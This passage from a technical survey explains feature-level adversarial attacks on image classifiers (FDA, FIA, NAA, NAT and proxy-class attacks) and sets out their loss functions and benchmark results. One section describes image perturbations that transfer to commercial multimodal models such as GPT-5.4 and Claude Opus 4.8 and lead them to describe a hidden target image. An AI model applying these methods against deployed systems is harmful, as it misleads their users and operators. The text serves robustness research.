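Most of the victim models' wrong predictions were still labels other than the chosen one. The distance version made ResNet-50 misclassify 81.7% of the images built on DenseNet-121, but only 30.9% received the chosen label. VGG-19 was a poor surrogate, and its best layer averaged only 2.3% in a smaller test with ten classes.

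The researchers trained the small classifiers on the layers of all three networks, then used them to measure how much an adversarial example raised the probability of the chosen class at each layer of the surrogate and the victim. MI-FGSM raised it mainly in the last layers of the surrogate. The best feature-level attacks raised it throughout both the surrogate and the victim. In the victim, the increase was up to about 80 percentage points when the surrogate was DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50, and about 40 when it was VGG-19.

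This measurement is more direct evidence than a success rate because it shows the victim's hidden layers moving towards the chosen class. But each network has its own small classifiers, which can use different neurons to detect the class, so the measurement compares classes rather than neurons.

Attacks on early layers caused many errors but rarely produced the chosen class, because the resemblance to that class faded in later layers. Inkawhich and colleagues proposed that the best layer to attack is where the network has formed the classes but has not yet begun to process them in ways specific to its architecture. As evidence, they reported that the small classifiers began to agree much more closely with the surrogate's output just after this layer. However, this agreement would tend to rise near the output of any network, even if its late features were shared with other networks.

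### Several layers at once

Resembling the chosen class in one layer doesn't ensure that the surrogate outputs that class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, therefore summed the FDA loss over up to five layers and put the output label back in:

$$L(x') = \sum_l \lambda_l \left[ p(y^t \mid \phi_l(x')) + \eta \, \frac{\lVert \phi_l(x') - \phi_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert \phi_l(x) \rVert_2} \right] - \gamma J(x', y^t)$$

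The weights $\lambda_l$ are equal and add up to 1, and $J(x', y^t)$ is the cross-entropy for the chosen label. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 16, targeted success rates were:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| One layer | 19.4% | 13.6% | 7.1% |
| One layer and output label | 40.3% | 24.9% | 13.2% |
| Five layers | 38.6% | 31.0% | 15.1% |
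| Five layers and output label | 57.9% | 43.5% | 22.9% |

The researchers chose the layers by how well attacks on them transferred to DenseNet-121, so the results in the first column are somewhat inflated. They did not use VGG-16 or MobileNetV2 to choose the layers.

The output label is almost useless for targeted transfer on its own, but adding it to a feature-level attack helps a great deal. This suggests that some of the information in the last layers is not specific to the surrogate and is shared with other networks, at least those trained on the same 1,000 classes.

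All these networks learned from the same photographs, which could itself make them alike. To test this, the researchers built two 15-class datasets that shared ten labels but no images. For example, the "bird" class contained jays and magpies in one dataset and robins and chickadees in the other. The five-layer attack with the output label, built on a ResNet-50 trained on the first dataset, caused a DenseNet-121 trained on the second dataset to output the chosen label 63.1% of the time, compared with 11.7% for MI-FGSM. With a surrogate trained on the victim's own dataset, the feature-level attack reached 78.5%, so sharing photographs helped but was not essential.

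The match between the two tasks mattered more. The same 15-class surrogate reached only 12.6% against a network trained on all of ImageNet, which has to make much finer distinctions. From full ImageNet to the second 15-class dataset, the five-layer attack reached 45.5% without the output label and 36.3% with it, apparently because the surrogate's boundaries between 1,000 classes matched those of a 15-class victim poorly.

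### Victims with no labels in common

If the victim's labels are all different from the surrogate's, the surrogate has no class to aim for. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, aimed for a substitute, which they call the proxy class. The attack has three stages:

1. Send ordinary images from each surrogate class to the victim and record the labels it returns. The results form a correspondence matrix, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of images of surrogate class $i$ that the victim labels $j$.
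2. For a chosen victim label $j$, find a surrogate class with a high entry in column $j$. This is the proxy.
3. Build the adversarial example on the surrogate, using the multi-layer FDA loss with the proxy in place of the chosen class.

The first stage needs some access to the victim, but only to its labels and only for unaltered images.

The researchers grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader classes and split these into two sets of 15. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on the first set, used both together as the surrogate, and attacked six victim networks trained on the second. The surrogate and the victims had no labels or training images in common.

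For example, "large vehicle" is a label in the victims but not in the surrogates, which have "small vehicle" instead. A victim has no "small vehicle" label, so it assigns a photograph of a small vehicle to the closest label it has. If it classifies 80 out of 100 such photographs as "large vehicle", the matrix entry is 0.8, and "small vehicle" becomes the proxy. The attacker then alters a photograph of something else, such as a crab, until the surrogates' hidden layers respond much as they do to small vehicles. In the experiment, the victims classified images altered in this way as "large vehicle" 65.3% of the time on average.

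Other pairs varied widely. The table gives average targeted success over the six victims:

| Chosen label (victim) | Proxy (surrogate) | MI-FGSM | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

All five pairs had high entries in the correspondence matrix, so a high entry doesn't guarantee success. Victim models often labelled real boats as large vehicles. Steering an image towards "boat" caused some error 59.9% of the time, but it almost never made the victim models label the image as a large vehicle. This may be because they recognised real boats by patterns that the perturbation didn't reproduce, such as their overall shape.

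If two networks with no labels in common respond to the same perturbation, the perturbation probably adds patterns that are found in many vehicles and that both networks have learned to detect. Memorizing the same photographs or learning a boundary between the same two classes can't explain the shared response. The two networks may still use quite different neurons to detect these patterns.

The test also separates labels more thoroughly than concepts, since small and large vehicles look alike and both sets came from ImageNet. In a second split with less overlap in meaning, which put all the dogs on one side and cats and vehicles on the other, the best pair ("large vehicle" through "train") reached 44.8%.

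The researchers also used ordinary ImageNet surrogates to attack networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories. Steering towards "mountain tent" produced "campsite" 59.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% for MI-FGSM. Steering towards "geyser" produced "hot spring" only 6.6% of the time. They had picked 20 promising class pairs in advance, so these rates don't apply to arbitrary targets.

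### Matching image encoders to attack commercial models

Recent work applies the same idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Many of these models use an image encoder, a network that turns the image into features that the language model takes as input. The attacker uses public encoders as surrogates and alters an image until its features resemble those of a target image. This is similar to the 2019 Activation Attack, but with encoder features in place of a classifier's hidden layer. The attack succeeds if the victim model describes the target image instead of what a person would see in the altered one.

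*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) matches both a summary feature of the whole image and groups of features from its patches. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model.) *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes the patch matching more flexible and optimises the image under varied brightness and colour. It uses five surrogates at once, three of them versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions.

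The main test used 1,000 pairs of images with a limit of 16. Each victim described the altered image and the target image, and another model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as success. The attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average against six commercial models, ranging from 67.2% for GPT-5.4 to 82.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Against five newer models, tested in August 2026, the average was 66.7%. In a smaller test on the first six models, six methods of cleaning the image before the victim receives it lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 68.8%.

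A score of 0.5 means roughly that the two descriptions have the same main subject. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, another paper from 2026, shows how much the success rate depends on this threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, its attack succeeded 54.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 17.7% on GPT-5.4. An older attack in the same comparison dropped from 22.4% to 6.4% on GPT-4o when the threshold rose from 0.8 to 0.9. The victim models often described the target's subject but much less often its details.

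The same perturbation can work on many images. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes an attack that learns one perturbation per target and adds it to any image. It succeeded 61.7% of the time against GPT-4o on images not used to learn the perturbation. The perturbation must therefore carry much of the target's content itself, rather than exploit weak points in a particular starting image.

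These results are weaker evidence that networks learn the same features independently, because the victims may be related to the surrogates. Jia and colleagues note that many vision-language models reuse ready-made encoders such as CLIP. If a commercial model's encoder began as a copy of a surrogate, the attack would partly be transferring between versions of the same network. The training images may also overlap, since one of the CLIP surrogates learned from LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. Outsiders can't check either possibility for closed models. In the experiments with separate ImageNet classes, by contrast, the researchers controlled both the labels and the training images.

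Some of the open models in the 2026 tests have a known relative among the surrogates. The smallest InternVL3 model was a surrogate, and the attack succeeded 87.1% of the time on the largest InternVL3 model, compared with 82.3% on the unrelated Qwen2.5-VL-72B. An earlier attack with the same surrogates showed the opposite pattern, succeeding 44.0% of the time on the InternVL3 model and 57.1% on Qwen. Being in the same family gave no consistent advantage, but this comparison can't rule out that all the models share an encoder or training data.

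## Weighting neurons by their importance

NRDM treats positive neurons, which raise the score of the correct class, the same as negative neurons, which lower it. A more selective attack would push the two kinds in opposite directions and focus on the neurons that affect the score most, because the perturbation limit keeps the attacker from moving every neuron as far as they would like.

The attacker must therefore estimate a sign and a size for each neuron from the surrogate. The Feature Disruptive Attack (2019) uses the neuron's activation, the Feature Importance-aware Attack (2021) uses an average of gradients, and the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (2022) uses the neuron's share of the network's output. In all three, a neuron is one entry of a feature map. Below, $y_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on image $x$ (so $y$ no longer stands for the label), and $F(x)$ is the surrogate's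 score for the correct class.

### Splitting neurons by activation

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, proposed the Feature Disruptive Attack, a different method from the Feature Distribution Attack, which has the same initials. To see how attacking the class scores affects the hidden layers, they searched for a picture that would produce the same activations as an attacked image. After an ordinary iterative attack, the search gave nearly the same picture as it did for the clean image, so the hidden layers still held much of the original content even though the network's label was wrong.

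Their attack sorts neurons by how active they are on the clean image. At each position in a layer, it averages the activations over all channels. It treats neurons above this average as supporting the current prediction and neurons below it as not supporting it. The loss for one layer compares the two groups:

$$L(x') = \log \lVert y_{\text{low}}(x') \rVert_2 - \log \lVert y_{\text{high}}(x') \rVert_2$$

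The attack increases the sum of these losses across all the network's non-linear stages. Each loss is a difference of logarithms, which is the logarithm of a ratio, so halving the size of the high group counts as much as doubling the size of the low group. Each neuron stays in its original group throughout the attack.

A neuron's activation is a poor guide to whether its influence on a class is positive or negative. Many image networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with 0, so their neurons' activations are never negative. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that such a neuron can still count for or against a class.

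For example, suppose the score of the correct class is $P - N/2$, and the clean image gives $P = 3$ and $N = 5$, so the score is 0.5. The average activation is 4, so the attack treats N as supporting the class and P as not supporting it. If it then lowers N by 2 and raises P by 2, the score rises to $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$, and the network becomes more confident in the correct label.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same weakness in a real network. They removed filters (whole channels) from GoogLeNet one at a time and recorded how far the top class's score dropped. For each of 100 images, they tested the ten filters that each measure of importance ranked highest. Activation barely correlated with the drop (0.07), while the gradient multiplied by the activation correlated strongly (0.92). However, the test favours the second measure because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient.

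Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that some highly active neurons may not support the prediction, but find the rule a usable approximation. Their main results are for the network under direct attack. On Inception v3, with five steps and a limit of 4, their attack changed the label of 99.8% of images, compared with 99.2% for an output-label attack. It also pushed the original label down to an average rank of 669 out of 1,000 classes, compared with 525 for the output-label attack.

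They also tested a limited kind of transfer. Show-and-Tell, a captioning system, contains a copy of Inception v3 that its developers had trained for a further two million steps. They built adversarial examples on the original Inception v3 with a limit of 8. Their attack lowered CIDEr, a score for caption quality, from 103.2 to 4.9, whereas MI-FGSM lowered it only to 49.2. Replacing the image with pure noise gave 2.8. The disturbance survived the further training, but because the attacked network was derived from the one used to build the examples, the result provides little evidence about transfer to networks that learned their features separately.

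### Averaging gradients over masked images

The gradient $\partial F / \partial y_j$ gives the attacker both a sign and a size. If it is positive, raising the neuron a little raises the score of the correct class. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) of Wang, Guo and colleagues uses these gradients as weights, but not the gradients of the clean image alone, which they consider too noisy and too specific to the surrogate. The attack has four stages:

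1. Make 30 copies of the clean image. In each copy, set every pixel to zero with probability 0.3, or 0.1 if the victim is adversarially trained.
2. Run each copy through the surrogate and compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to every neuron in the chosen layer.
3. Add up the 30 gradients for each neuron and scale the results so that their squares add up to 1. This gives a weight $w_j$ for each neuron.
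4. Keep the weights fixed and use MI-FGSM to change the image so as to minimise

$$L(x') = \sum_j w_j \, y_j(x')$$

Minimising this sum lowers the activations of neurons with positive weights and raises those of neurons with negative weights. In the earlier example, the score was P minus N, so the weights are proportional to 1 and −1. The loss is therefore lowest when P falls and N rises, which was the only change that fooled the network.

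Apart from a constant, FIA's loss has the same form as ILA's projection loss, since both push the layer's activations in a fixed direction. FIA bases its direction on how strongly each neuron affects the class score, while ILA takes its direction from an earlier attack.

The masks are meant to separate the object's features from those specific to the surrogate. A masked photograph of a dog still shows the dog's outline and general texture, so the gradients of neurons that respond to the dog should stay similar from copy to copy. Suppose one neuron has gradients of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 on three masked copies, while another has 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1. The second neuron looks more important on the first copy alone, but its average gradient is 0, compared with 0.4 for the first neuron.

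Wang and colleagues tested FIA on the 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition, with a limit of 16 and ten steps. They ran the Feature Disruptive Attack on the same single layer as FIA, whereas its original version uses all layers. These are the success rates with Inception v4 as the victim:

| Attack | From Inception v3 | From Inception-ResNet v2 | From ResNet-152 | From VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
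| MI-FGSM | 41.6% | 52.5% | 48.2% | 81.1% |
| NRDM | 60.3% | 67.3% | 59.1% | 72.8% |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 42.4% | 67.8% | 52.3% | 76.7% |
| FIA | 83.5% | 77.5% | 81.1% | 95.6% |

In the VGG-16 column, FIA raises the success rate by about 14 percentage points over MI-FGSM, whereas TAP gained nothing from that surrogate. This bears on the vanishing-gradient explanation of TAP, because it shows that a hidden-layer loss can improve transfer even where vanishing gradients are not much of a problem, provided it weights the neurons well.

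The comparison with MI-FGSM makes FIA look somewhat stronger than it is, because other output-label attacks transfer better. One of them resizes the image at random before computing each gradient and spreads part of the perturbation onto neighbouring pixels. It reached 70.5%, 78.0%, 76.6% and 89.5% in the same four tests, narrowly beating FIA when the adversarial examples were generated on Inception-ResNet v2.

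Wang and colleagues also compared three losses that differed only in their weights. Adversarial examples transferred much better with averaged gradients as weights than with the clean image's gradients or a plain feature distance. This shows that averaging matters, but we can't tell from it how much the hidden layer matters, because averaging over altered copies can also help an output-label attack. None of the output-label attacks in the comparison averaged its gradients over the same masked copies.

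### Saturated neurons

A gradient describes only what happens when a neuron changes by a small amount. If the class score has levelled off, the gradient can be zero even though the neuron is responsible for much of the score. Researchers call this saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function that works equally well for a single neuron:

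$$F(y) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - y)$$

The score equals $y$ until $y = 1$, then stays at 1. Suppose the neuron's activation $y$ is 0 on a black image and 2 on the real image. The gradient of the score at $y = 2$ is 0, so an attack that used this gradient as a weight would give the neuron a weight of 0, even though the score would drop from 1 to 0 without it.

Averaging the gradient over the whole range solves this. The gradient is 1 while $y$ goes from 0 to 1 and 0 while $y$ goes from 1 to 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying the change in the neuron by this average gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is how much the score rose.

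FIA's masks already help with saturation, because removing pixels can bring a neuron back to the range where the score still responds. How much they help depends on how deeply the neuron is saturated. Suppose its activation is the sum of equal contributions from nine pixels. At an activation of 2, a masked copy has to lose at least five of the nine before the activation drops below 1. At an activation of 1.2, losing two is enough. The average gradients are then:

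| Images used for the average | Activation 1.2 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image only | 0 | 0 |
| Masked copies, 10% of pixels removed | 0.23 | 0.001 |
| Masked copies, 30% of pixels removed | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Copies dimmed in even steps to black | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Masking 30% of the pixels works almost as well as dimming for the slightly saturated neuron but much less well for the deeply saturated one. Real neurons are less predictable because the isolated spots left by a mask can activate some filters more strongly.

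Masking more pixels would reach more of the saturated neurons, but it also breaks up the object. In FIA's tests, removing half the pixels lowered the success rate considerably. Removing 20% to 30% worked best against ordinary victim models, and around 10% against adversarially trained ones. Dimming the image partly avoids this trade-off, because a darker photograph still has all its outlines.

### Dividing the class score among neurons

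The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) of Zhang and colleagues uses dimmed copies. It comes from a method for dividing the network's output among its neurons. Let $b$ be a black image, and let the image brighten steadily from $b$ to the clean image $x$:

$$x_\alpha = b + \alpha (x - b), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1$$

As $\alpha$ increases, pixel $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - b_i$. By the chain rule, the class score changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - b_i) \, \partial F / \partial x_i$. Adding up this rate along the whole path gives the total change in the score:

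$$\sum_i (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha) \, d\alpha = F(x) - F(b)$$

Each term on the left is one pixel's attribution, which Sundararajan and colleagues call its integrated gradient. They call the equality completeness because the attributions account for the whole change. A black image usually scores close to zero for any class, so the attributions add up to roughly $F(x)$.

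The next step moves the credit from the pixels to a hidden layer. A pixel affects the output only through the neurons of that layer, so its gradient splits into one part for each neuron:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j} \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Collecting everything that passes through neuron $j$ gives its attribution:

$$A_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_\alpha) \left[ \sum_i (x_i - b_i) \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}(x_\alpha) \right] d\alpha$$

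Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced this quantity, which they call conductance. The first factor is how strongly the score responds to the neuron, and the factor in square brackets is how fast the neuron changes as the image brightens. The sum of $A_j$ over all neurons in the layer again equals $F(x) - F(b)$, whichever layer the attacker chooses.

In GoogLeNet, removing an average of 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance, out of 5,484 in the layers studied, changed the network's label. Only three of 100 images needed more than ten removals. This supports the idea that an attack should concentrate on a few neurons, though each removal deleted a whole channel, which a small change to the image can't do.

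The two end images determine the total, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that each neuron's share depends on the path between them. Suppose the score is the product of two neurons, and both go from 0 to 1. If they rise together, each receives half of the final score. If the first rises completely before the second begins, the second receives the whole score, because the score stays at 0 while the first rises. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight path because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. This reason concerns fairness and has no direct connection with transfer.

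### The zero-covariance assumption

Computers approximate the integral by sampling $n$ points along the path, which are copies of the image at $1/n$, $2/n$ and so on up to full brightness. For sample $m$, let $g_m$ be the gradient of the score with respect to neuron $j$, and let $s_m$ be the rate in square brackets. Then

$$A_j \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} g_m s_m$$

Zhang and colleagues object to the cost of this formula. Finding $s_m$ directly takes a separate gradient calculation for each neuron, and they put the total at nearly a million for every sample. They therefore assume that $g_m$ and $s_m$ have zero covariance along the path, meaning that high values of one do not tend to go with high or low values of the other. The average of the products is then the product of the averages:

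$$A_j \approx \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} g_m \right) \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} s_m \right) \approx \bar{g}_j \, \left[ y_j(x) - y_j(b) \right]$$

The second factor simplifies because adding up the neuron's rate of change along the path gives its total change. A neuron's attribution is therefore roughly its change in activation multiplied by its average gradient. Each sample now needs only one gradient calculation for all the neurons in the layer.

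Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that $g_m$ depends on the layers after the chosen one and $s_m$ on the layers before it. But both are computed on the same dimmed image, so they can change together as it brightens, even if the two sets of layers share no weights.

The saturation example shows how the approximation can fail. When $y$ rises steadily from 0 to 2, its rate of change is constant, so the covariance is zero and the approximation gives the exact answer, 1. If the neuron instead stays at 0 until the image reaches half its brightness and then rises steadily to 2, the score's gradient is 1 for the first three-quarters of the path, until $y$ reaches 1, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.75 and the neuron's total change is still 2, so the approximation gives 1.5. The exact attribution is still 1, because the score rises only from 0 to 1.

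The error equals the covariance that the assumption leaves out. Exact attributions always add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness. The approximate attributions are guaranteed to do so only if the assumption holds for every neuron. Otherwise, their total is off by the sum of the missing covariances. NAA's claim that its weights accurately reflect each neuron's influence rests partly on completeness, which the approximation does not guarantee.

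Nor does cost force the attacker to make the assumption. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the quantity in square brackets is simply the neuron's own rate of change, so there is no need to compute it pixel by pixel. It is enough to record the activation at each sample and take the difference from the previous sample:

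$$A_j \approx \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}(x_m) \left[ y_j(x_m) - y_j(x_{m-1}) \right]$$

This also takes one gradient calculation per sample, and it approaches the exact attribution as the number of samples grows. In the late-starting neuron example, it gives an answer close to 1 with 100 samples.

### From attributions to an attack

NAA adds up the approximate attributions of every neuron in the layer and changes the image to make the total as small as possible. It computes the average gradients once, from dimmed copies of the clean image, and then keeps them fixed:

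$$L(x') = \sum_j \bar{g}_j \, \left[ y_j(x') - y_j(b) \right]$$

The activations on the black image, $y_j(b)$, are constants, so they don't affect how the attack changes the pixels. The remaining term, $\sum_j \bar{g}_j \, y_j(x')$, has the same form as FIA's loss. In its standard version, NAA therefore differs from FIA mainly in averaging the gradients over 30 dimmed copies of the image instead of 30 masked ones. NAA's implementation also follows SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, so noise may contribute to its results.

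NAA is a feature-level attack only because it freezes the average gradients, so they don't reflect how the surrogate's later layers respond as the image changes. If the attack instead recalculated exact attributions for the altered image at every step, completeness would make their total equal to $F(x') - F(b)$. Minimising that total would lower the score of the correct class, which is what an output-label attack does.

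Zhang and colleagues also argue that treating the earlier and later parts of the network as unrelated improves transfer as well as saving time. A victim might resemble the surrogate in its early layers but not in its late ones, they reason, and an attack that relied on how the two parts work together would then overfit. This is plausible, but their experiments vary the layer, the number of samples and the weighting, not the assumption. A direct test would compare NAA with an attack that uses fixed weights derived from exact attributions. In the example of the late-starting neuron, dividing the exact attribution by the change in activation gives a weight of 0.5, whereas NAA's weight is 0.75.

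A measure can also explain predictions well without being good for an attack. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the average gradient alone was a poor guide to which filters a prediction depended on. Its correlation with the effect of removing a filter was 0.49, compared with 0.79 for conductance, and removing its ten highest-ranked filters changed the label of only five images out of 100. But the gradient can be useful to an attacker where a good explanation isn't. Removing a negative neuron that is inactive on the clean image does nothing, so a good explanation gives it no credit, but raising it would lower the score of the correct class. The gradient can also lead the attacker to waste effort on an inactive positive neuron, which has a large gradient but, after a ReLU, can't go any lower.

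### What NAA gained

Zhang and colleagues tested NAA on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with a limit of 16 and ten steps. All the attacks used MI-FGSM's momentum. The table gives the results with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The last column shows results for the hardest victim, which the paper describes as an ensemble of three adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 networks.

| Attack | Inception v4 | ResNet v2 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 | Hardest ensemble |
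|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.1% | 32.7% | 22.9% | 8.1% |
| NRDM | 61.3% | 50.8% | 26.6% | 5.1% |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 42.9% | 35.4% | 19.3% | 2.3% |
| FIA | 83.2% | 71.6% | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| NAA | 85.0% | 77.1% | 61.5% | 31.5% |

On Inception v4, FIA accounted for almost all of the gain over NRDM, and NAA added less than two percentage points. NAA made a larger difference on the adversarially trained networks. Across the four surrogates, its lead over FIA was 1 to 6 points on ordinary victims but 11 to 17 points on the hardest ensemble. NRDM did worse than MI-FGSM on that ensemble, so disturbing a layer without regard to sign did not help there.

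Saturation might explain the pattern. FIA's recommended mask for adversarially trained victims removes only 10% of the pixels, which would leave deeply saturated neurons with almost no weight. But Wang and colleagues chose that mask because heavier ones, which should relieve saturation more, did worse against these victims. Dimming may help for some other reason, such as giving smoother weights. Neither paper measured how many neurons were saturated, so we can't tell from the experiments whether saturation is the cause.

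The Feature Disruptive Attack sometimes did surprisingly well with its crude split by activation. With ResNet v2 as the surrogate, it succeeded 84.1% of the time on Inception v4, compared with 81.6% for FIA and 85.0% for NAA. From Inception v4 to Inception v3, it also beat FIA slightly, by 84.8% to 84.1%. But on the hardest ensemble, it scored only 11.5% from ResNet v2, while FIA scored 29.3% and NAA 46.7%. Weighting each neuron precisely therefore seems to matter much more for some victims than for others.

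NAA's lead also shrinks against some defences. The researchers combined each attack with changes to the input image, such as random resizing, and tested the combinations against seven further defences. NAA averaged 57.9% and FIA 52.0%. Against a network trained on adversarial examples from PGD, a strong iterative attack, the figures were 46.8% for NAA, 44.9% for FIA and 42.6% for MI-FGSM. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues found much smaller gains over MI-FGSM for both FIA and NAA.

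Both papers attribute the improvement to features that networks share. Wang and colleagues say that averaged gradients pick out features of the object that are important to every model, and Zhang and colleagues say that the most critical features are common to different networks. Their direct evidence is a few heat maps of the image regions that influence a prediction. In these examples, the attack shifts those regions away from the object in both the surrogate and the victim. But heat maps show image regions rather than neurons, and a victim that has misclassified an image is likely to rely on different regions anyway. The attacks compute every weight on the surrogate, and neither paper checks whether neurons with large weights have counterparts in the victim.

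### The choice of layer, sign and size

NAA's adversarial examples transferred best when it attacked the middle layers of Inception v3. Attacking deep layers worked better on Inception v3 itself but worse on other networks, and attacking the first layers transferred poorly. FIA showed the same pattern with Inception v3 and VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that shallow features have little influence on the output and attacks on deep features overfit the surrogate, much as Huang and colleagues had reasoned for ILA. For FIA, the researchers shortlisted a few middle layers and chose among them using experimental results, which an attacker without access to the victim networks would not have.

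To compare positive and negative neurons, Zhang and colleagues gave them separate terms in the loss:

$$L(x') = \sum_{A_j \geq 0} f_p(A_j) - \gamma \sum_{A_j < 0} f_n(-A_j)$$

Here $A_j$ is the approximate attribution of neuron $j$ on the altered image, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to neurons with negative attributions. At $\gamma = 0$ the attack works only on neurons with positive attributions. Transfer improved as $\gamma$ rose to 1, then declined. Strengthening the evidence against the correct class therefore improves transfer beyond what suppressing the evidence for it achieves alone. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of neuron are equally important, but the experiment shows only that weighting them equally works best. The layer may contain more neurons of one kind, or one kind may have larger attributions.

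The sign of an attribution can also differ from the sign of the gradient. If a neuron is more active on the black image than on the photograph, its change in activation is negative, so a positive average gradient gives it a negative attribution. NAA would still lower this neuron, because lowering it reduces the class score. In this experiment, "positive" and "negative" therefore describe a neuron's contribution relative to a black image, which does not always match the direction in which the attacker should push it.

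The functions $f_p$ and $f_n$ control how much emphasis goes to neurons with large attributions. If two positive neurons have attributions of 9 and 1, a linear function reduces the loss by 1 when either attribution falls by 1. With a square function, lowering the larger one by 1 reduces the loss by 17, from 81 to 64, while lowering the smaller one reduces it by only 1. With a square root, the reductions are about 0.17 and 1, so the smaller attribution gets more emphasis. The researchers tried logarithmic, square root, linear, square and exponential functions for each kind of neuron, and the linear function worked best for both.

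They interpret this as evidence that attributions of different sizes are equally important. Even with linear functions, the attack weights each neuron by its average gradient, unlike NRDM, which gives every neuron the same weight. Neurons with a stronger effect on the class score are therefore pushed harder, and emphasising the largest or smallest attributions beyond this brings no benefit. Later work has mostly tried to improve the weights themselves. For example, *DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the straight path from a black image with a path that follows the noisy steps of an attack, and kept the zero-covariance assumption.

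## Training a separate attack for each neuron

NAA and the other attacks on classifiers described so far compute each adversarial example from scratch, usually with ten or more gradient steps through the surrogate. In a generator attack, the attacker first trains a second network, the generator, which can then turn any image into an adversarial example in a single pass.

Neuron Attack for Transferability (NAT), which Krishna Kanth Nakka and Alexandre Alahi published in 2025, trains a separate generator for each neuron in a layer. Here, "neuron" means a whole channel. NAT was designed to address a weakness in two earlier attacks, LTP and BIA, which train one generator against the whole layer.

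### How a generator attack works

The generator takes an image $x$ and outputs a picture $G(x)$ of the same size. This picture may look nothing like the original, so the attack clips every pixel to within the perturbation limit:

$$x' = \min(x + \epsilon,\; \max(G(x),\; x - \epsilon))$$

With a limit of 10, a pixel with the value 100 becomes 110 if the generator outputs 180, and 104 if it outputs 104.

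Training repeats four steps over a large set of images:

1. Pass a clean image through the surrogate and record the activations of the chosen layer.
2. Pass the same image through the generator and clip the result.
3. Pass the clipped image through the surrogate and record the activations again.
4. Compute a loss from the two sets of activations, and adjust the generator's weights to improve it. The surrogate's weights stay fixed.

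The gradient travels back through the surrogate to the pixels, as in the earlier attacks, and then continues into the generator's weights.

The first generators of this kind, GAP and CDA, took their loss from the surrogate's class scores. LTP, the attack in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, instead maximises the squared distance between the activations of one middle layer:

$$L = \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_2^2$$

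This is the square of NRDM's distance. The supplement to *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* compares a generator with a ten-step iterative attack using the same loss and a limit of 10. Averaged over five surrogates, the iterative attack changed unseen networks' labels for 41.8% of images, and the generator did so for 86.8%. One likely reason is that a generator has to work on a whole training set, so it can't rely on the details of a single image. The comparison probably overstates the generator's advantage, because NRDM kept improving for up to 100 steps.

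### What LTP gained from a middle layer

LTP's advantage over GAP and CDA depended on the surrogate. The table shows average fooling rates (the share of images whose label changes) on four other networks, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 10.

| Surrogate | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 62.6% | 66.3% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 90.5% |
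| Inception v3 | 88.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 94.9% |

VGG-16 was the weakest surrogate for all three attacks, and it is the only one that Nakka and Alahi used for NAT.

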